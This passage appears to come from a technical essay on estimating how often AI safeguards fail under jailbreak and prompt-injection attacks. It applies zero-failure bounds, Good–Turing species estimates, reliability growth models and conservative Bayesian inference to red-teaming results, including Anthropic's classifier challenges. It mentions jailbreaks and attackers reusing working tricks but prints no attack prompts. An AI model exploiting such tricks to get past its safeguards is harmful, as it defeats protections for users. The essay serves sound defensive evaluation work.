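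Live traffic gives much weaker bounds on the failure rate than you might expect from its volume. Feng and colleagues extend their model to traffic in which only some requests are harmful. If one request in 500 is an attack, 10,000 requests without a failure contain only about 20 attacks, which puts the failure rate per attack below about 14%. Even if the true rate were 5%, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no failures in that many requests.

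*A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* lists two further assumptions behind such claims, that the judge is perfect and that the test chooses each case with the same probability as real use does. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the 0.1% bound becomes 0.2%. The second assumption causes more trouble, because the bound covers only the mixture of attacks in the test. If all 3,000 prompts wrapped a request in fiction, the clean result is not evidence about requests written in code. The formula also requires held-out cases.

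The bound can be much weaker if the trials are not independent. Salako and Zhao use a model in which one failure makes the next trial more likely to fail. Suppose the failure rate is 0.1%, but each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so failures come in runs of about ten. The system would then have a 74% chance of passing 3,000 trials in a row, compared with 5% if the trials were independent. With failures this clustered, the clean result would support an upper bound on the failure rate no tighter than about 1%.

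Anthropic's browser tests have this weakness. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 with both safeguards on in any of the 129 environments. If Anthropic made ten attempts in each environment, as in its earlier test, and all were independent, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.2%. If attempts in the same environment always have the same result, there are only 129 independent trials and the bound is 2.3%.

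The same formula works if we count attackers instead of attempts. None of the roughly 183 people who attacked the prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers found a universal jailbreak, which puts the share of similar people who would succeed under the same conditions below about 1.6%. In the later public challenge, which used different filters, four of 339 participants (1.2%) got answers to all the questions. At that rate, a group of 183 would have no successes about 11% of the time.

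### Forecasting the worst request

A count of zero failures does not include near misses. Many requests that pass still have a small chance of failing, and those chances can help estimate the risk from requests nobody has sent yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability of an unwanted output for each of 100 to 1,000 test queries, then uses the pattern among the highest probabilities to forecast the highest one among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries. In tests on two Claude models and their base models, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million, but not to check whether a patch cut the risk by a third.

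*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts, using 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. But it split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, so nearly every request must have appeared in both the test set and the set meant to be unseen, which makes forecasting easier.

### Counting kinds of failure

Ecologists have long faced a similar problem when they catch a sample of insects in a forest and want to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a species they have not seen. *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. Each input corresponds to an insect and each kind of program behaviour to a species.

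The central tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives as

chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once)/(number of attempts).

Suppose 2,000 attempts on an unpatched model produce 160 failures of 40 kinds, and 12 of those kinds appear only once. The chance that the next attempt produces a new kind of failure is about 12/2,000, or 0.6%. To see why, imagine that each attempt in turn had been the last. In 12 of the 2,000 cases, it would have produced a kind of failure that the other 1,999 attempts had not produced.

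By the same estimate, about 0.6% of similar attempts would still fail if the developer eliminated all 40 known kinds of failure without causing new ones. Because the estimate is based on a count of only twelve, chance alone could easily have made it 0.3% or 0.9%.

The number of kinds seen exactly twice helps estimate how many remain unseen. If there are eight, the formula in Böhme's paper gives 12²/(2 × 8), or nine unseen kinds. Another 2,000 attempts should reveal six or seven of them and lower the chance that the next attempt finds a new kind to about 0.16%. A developer can use such forecasts to decide whether more red-teaming is worth the money. Böhme describes a certification scheme for medical devices that did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, so each tester decided from experience when to stop.

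The method can be useful even if no attempt has failed, as long as the developer also sorts harmless outputs into kinds. A first failure would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of finding any new kind is an upper limit on the chance of finding a failure. As with every judge, this limit covers only failures that the sorting method can recognise.

### Attackers who search and failures without causes

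The Good–Turing estimate assumes that attempts are independent and come from the same source. Red-teamers who find a trick that works tend to use it again, so a kind of failure that would have appeared once appears ten times, and the estimate is too low. If a reward programme pays only for new tricks, people avoid repeating themselves, and the estimate may be too high.

Böhme tested the method with a fuzzer called AFL, which also builds on inputs that worked. Over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, the estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as testing went on. But they apply to what the same fuzzer would find next, and an attacker with a different method could find much more.

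With human red-teamers, it is safer to treat each person as one observation. If 50 people find 40 kinds of failure between them, and 12 of those kinds are each found by only one person, the next person should discover 12/50, or 0.24, new kinds on average. If an AI agent remembers earlier conversations, one attempt can also influence the next. For software with this problem, Böhme advises restoring exactly the same starting state before every test.

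Developers also have to decide what counts as a kind of failure. Ideally, each kind would have its own cause, but the causes are unknown, so developers have to sort failures by symptoms such as the topic or the trick used. The estimated chance of a new kind depends heavily on how finely they sort. If the 160 failures above fall into five broad topics and every topic appears many times, the estimate is zero. If every failing prompt counts as its own kind, the estimate is 160/2,000, or 8%.

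*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a more useful rule, grouping failures that the same mitigation would deal with, and has GPT-5.6 Sol do the sorting. This suits a developer who wants to know how many more patches will be needed, though whether one patch would fix two failures is a guess until somebody tries it. The paper also provides an upper bound on the chance of an unseen kind of failure that remains valid however often the developer checks it. In one test, the bound was correct more than 95% of the time, as intended. Two bounds based on Good–Turing were correct every time, which suggests that they were looser than necessary.

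### Inferring progress from a series of repairs

Reliability growth models use the times between failures to estimate how many faults remain. If failures become rarer as engineers repair the faults that cause them, the lengthening gaps indicate how many are left.

The Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972 is one of the earliest. It assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each adds the same amount φ to the failure rate, and that engineers repair a fault perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. Before the i-th failure, the rate is

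(N − i + 1) × φ.

If a chatbot had 40 faults that each added 0.2 percentage points to its failure rate, the rate would start at 8%. Repairing 15 of them would lower the rate to 5% and lengthen the average gap between failures from 12.5 attempts to 20.

In practice, the model is usually too optimistic. Littlewood and Sofer found that, for Musa's System 3, the best fit after every failure from the 25th to the 38th implied that no faults remained, but the program failed again each time. They attributed the bias to the assumption that all faults are equally likely to cause a failure. Faults that cause many failures tend to appear first, so early repairs lower the failure rate much more than later ones. Their own version of the model made better predictions but kept that assumption and was still too optimistic.

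Later models allow for repairs that don't work. One is Goel and Okumoto's version of the Jelinski–Moranda model, which *Software Reliability and Safety* (Tian, 2023) presents alongside the original. Its failure rate is φ × [N − p(i − 1)], which equals the Jelinski–Moranda rate when p is 1. If we read p as the chance that a repair succeeds and set it at one half, 15 attempted repairs lower the rate in the example only to 6.5%. If each attempt also had a 20% chance of adding an equal fault, the rate would be 7.1%. A model by Littlewood and Verrall can describe software that becomes less reliable over time.

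Patching one failure at a time also gets slower as it goes on. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026) models a system with M equally common errors. Each case lands on one of them at random and exposes it if it has not already been fixed. With 40 errors and repairs that work half the time, the paper's formula implies that fixing the first 20 takes about 54 cases on average and the other 20 about 288.

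Engineers can also estimate how well each repair works. US military programmes use a fix effectiveness factor, the share by which a repair reduces failures of a known kind. In the earlier example, known kinds account for 7.4 percentage points of the 8% failure rate and unseen kinds for 0.6. With a factor of 70%, the patched rate should be 0.3 × 7.4 + 0.6, or 2.8%. If the measured rate is 5%, the average factor is only about 41%, assuming the repairs caused no new failures.

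A US National Academies panel that reviewed these methods in 2015 noted that the factors come from experts or historical data, and that forecasts are too optimistic when they ignore unseen kinds of failure. AI developers can improve on expert opinion by running both versions on held-out variants of each failure.

The panel was more critical of using growth models to predict future reliability. The models generally assume that repairs are the only thing that changes between tests. If engineers repair a vehicle's faults in cold weather and then test it in the heat, it may fail more often even though it has fewer faults. The panel did not support such forecasts without thorough validation, and it expected validation to regularly show that the forecasts fail beyond the very near future.

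Attacks on AI systems are a similar change in conditions. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) notes that growth models typically assume a finite number of defects and describe only improvement. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) fits growth models that allow for outside influences to an AI system whose accuracy dropped under adversarial attacks and recovered after retraining on them. Models based on time alone could not describe that pattern. Even the models it used assume a fixed total number of failures that endless testing would reveal. That assumption is hard to defend for a language model, because every retraining can change its answers to any request.

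### Starting from the least favourable beliefs

Bayesian methods can combine test results with other evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. But few people know enough about a new system to justify a complete prior, and one chosen for convenience may make the system look safer than it is. Researchers at City, University of London, and elsewhere have developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior that fits them and gives the least confidence in the system.

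Suppose a developer needs a failure rate below b = 0.1% and believes, with probability θ, that the patched model meets a stricter goal of ε = 0.01%. The least favourable prior puts all the confidence exactly at 0.01% and all the doubt just above 0.1%, where a clean test is most likely to mislead. After n independent trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is low enough is at least

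θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

After 3,000 clean trials, the worst-case confidence is 62% for a developer who started with θ = 10%, 94% for one who started with 50% and 99% for one who started with 90%. These increases depend on the stricter goal. If the developer can say only that the rate has a 50% chance of being below 0.1%, the worst-case confidence stays at 50% however many clean trials follow, because all of that 50% could lie just below the limit.

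*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that when trials may be correlated, failure-free results eventually lower an assessor's confidence unless it was high enough at the start. A long run without failures is also what we would expect from a system whose failures come in rare, long bursts. The paper also shows that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim.

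The approach can also handle failures of unknown type. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers operating records that may not show which of two types a failure was. If there are two such failures, the assessor calculates the confidence for each of the three possible splits between the types and uses the lowest.

These results are cautious only if the stated beliefs and the statistical model are right. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, add that the least favourable prior depends on the claim being assessed. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a failure rate below 0.1% may not be the one that gives the lowest chance of surviving the next 1,000 attacks.

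### How much of the old version's record still counts

A developer who has tested an old version thoroughly would like to count that evidence towards the patched one. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict, since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. They propose that assessors state how confident they are that the change did no harm. For a repair of known defects, that confidence should reflect how often similar repairs have made things worse.

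Treating the patched version like the old one would be a mistake, even if it is certainly better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that using the old system's probabilities as the prior for the new one gives predictions that are too optimistic.

An invented example shows how this can happen. The old version is equally likely to have no flaw or a flaw that causes failures 1% of the time, and the patch would reduce that rate to 0.2%. The patched version then passes 300 tests. If the old version's probabilities are used as the prior, these tests nearly rule out a flaw, and the chance of passing another 1,000 seems to be 95%. But the patch also makes the flaw harder to detect, and 300 tests will often miss a flaw that causes failures 0.2% of the time, so the correct figure is 69%.

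Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, work out how far the old record can help under a condition they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must believe, with probability φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old version's failure rate turns out to be. As the old version's failure-free record grows without limit, the worst-case confidence in the new version approaches the formula above with φ in place of θ. The table uses θ = 50% and φ = 95%:

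| Clean trials of the patched version | Without the old record | With a very long clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 98% |
| 3,000 | 94% | 99.6% |

Before the patched version is tested, confidence in it cannot exceed φ, however good the old version's record is. Earlier work by the same group used a weaker belief, that new versions are usually no worse than old ones. It found that, past a certain point, more failure-free operation of the old version reduced the worst-case confidence in the new one. In the worst case under that belief, the change did harm precisely when the old version was very safe.

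Like monotonicity, unconditional improvement is easier to defend for an extra filter than for retraining. A more basic obstacle is that the result assumes the old version never failed, and the model in the running example failed 80 times in 1,000. The developer might have a clean record for some other category of harm and could carry that record over with a suitable φ for the patch's side effects, but the patched category needs new tests.

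### When attackers choose the next request

Nearly all of these methods were designed for inputs that come from a plant, a road or a program's ordinary users. Attackers look for inputs that make the model fail, then reuse them. Suppose one attack in 100,000 uses a trick that always works. A test of 3,000 attacks drawn from live use would miss the trick 97% of the time and put the failure rate below 0.1%, which would be correct at the time. If the trick is then posted online and a tenth of attackers adopt it, the failure rate rises to at least 10%, even though the model has not changed.

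More trials from last month's traffic would help little, since even 30,000 would miss the trick about three-quarters of the time. Red-teamers who search for new tricks are more likely to find it, but their results estimate how often such people succeed within a given budget, not how often the service will fail. A developer therefore needs both kinds of test and should date any bound based on live traffic.

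*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends monitoring for sudden changes in the failure rate and deciding in advance what should trigger a new assessment. For a chatbot, the triggers could include a new model version, a new tool for the model, or a public jailbreak that works on a competitor's model. After any of these, the 3,000 clean trials no longer support the 0.1% bound, and the developer has to draw a fresh sample.
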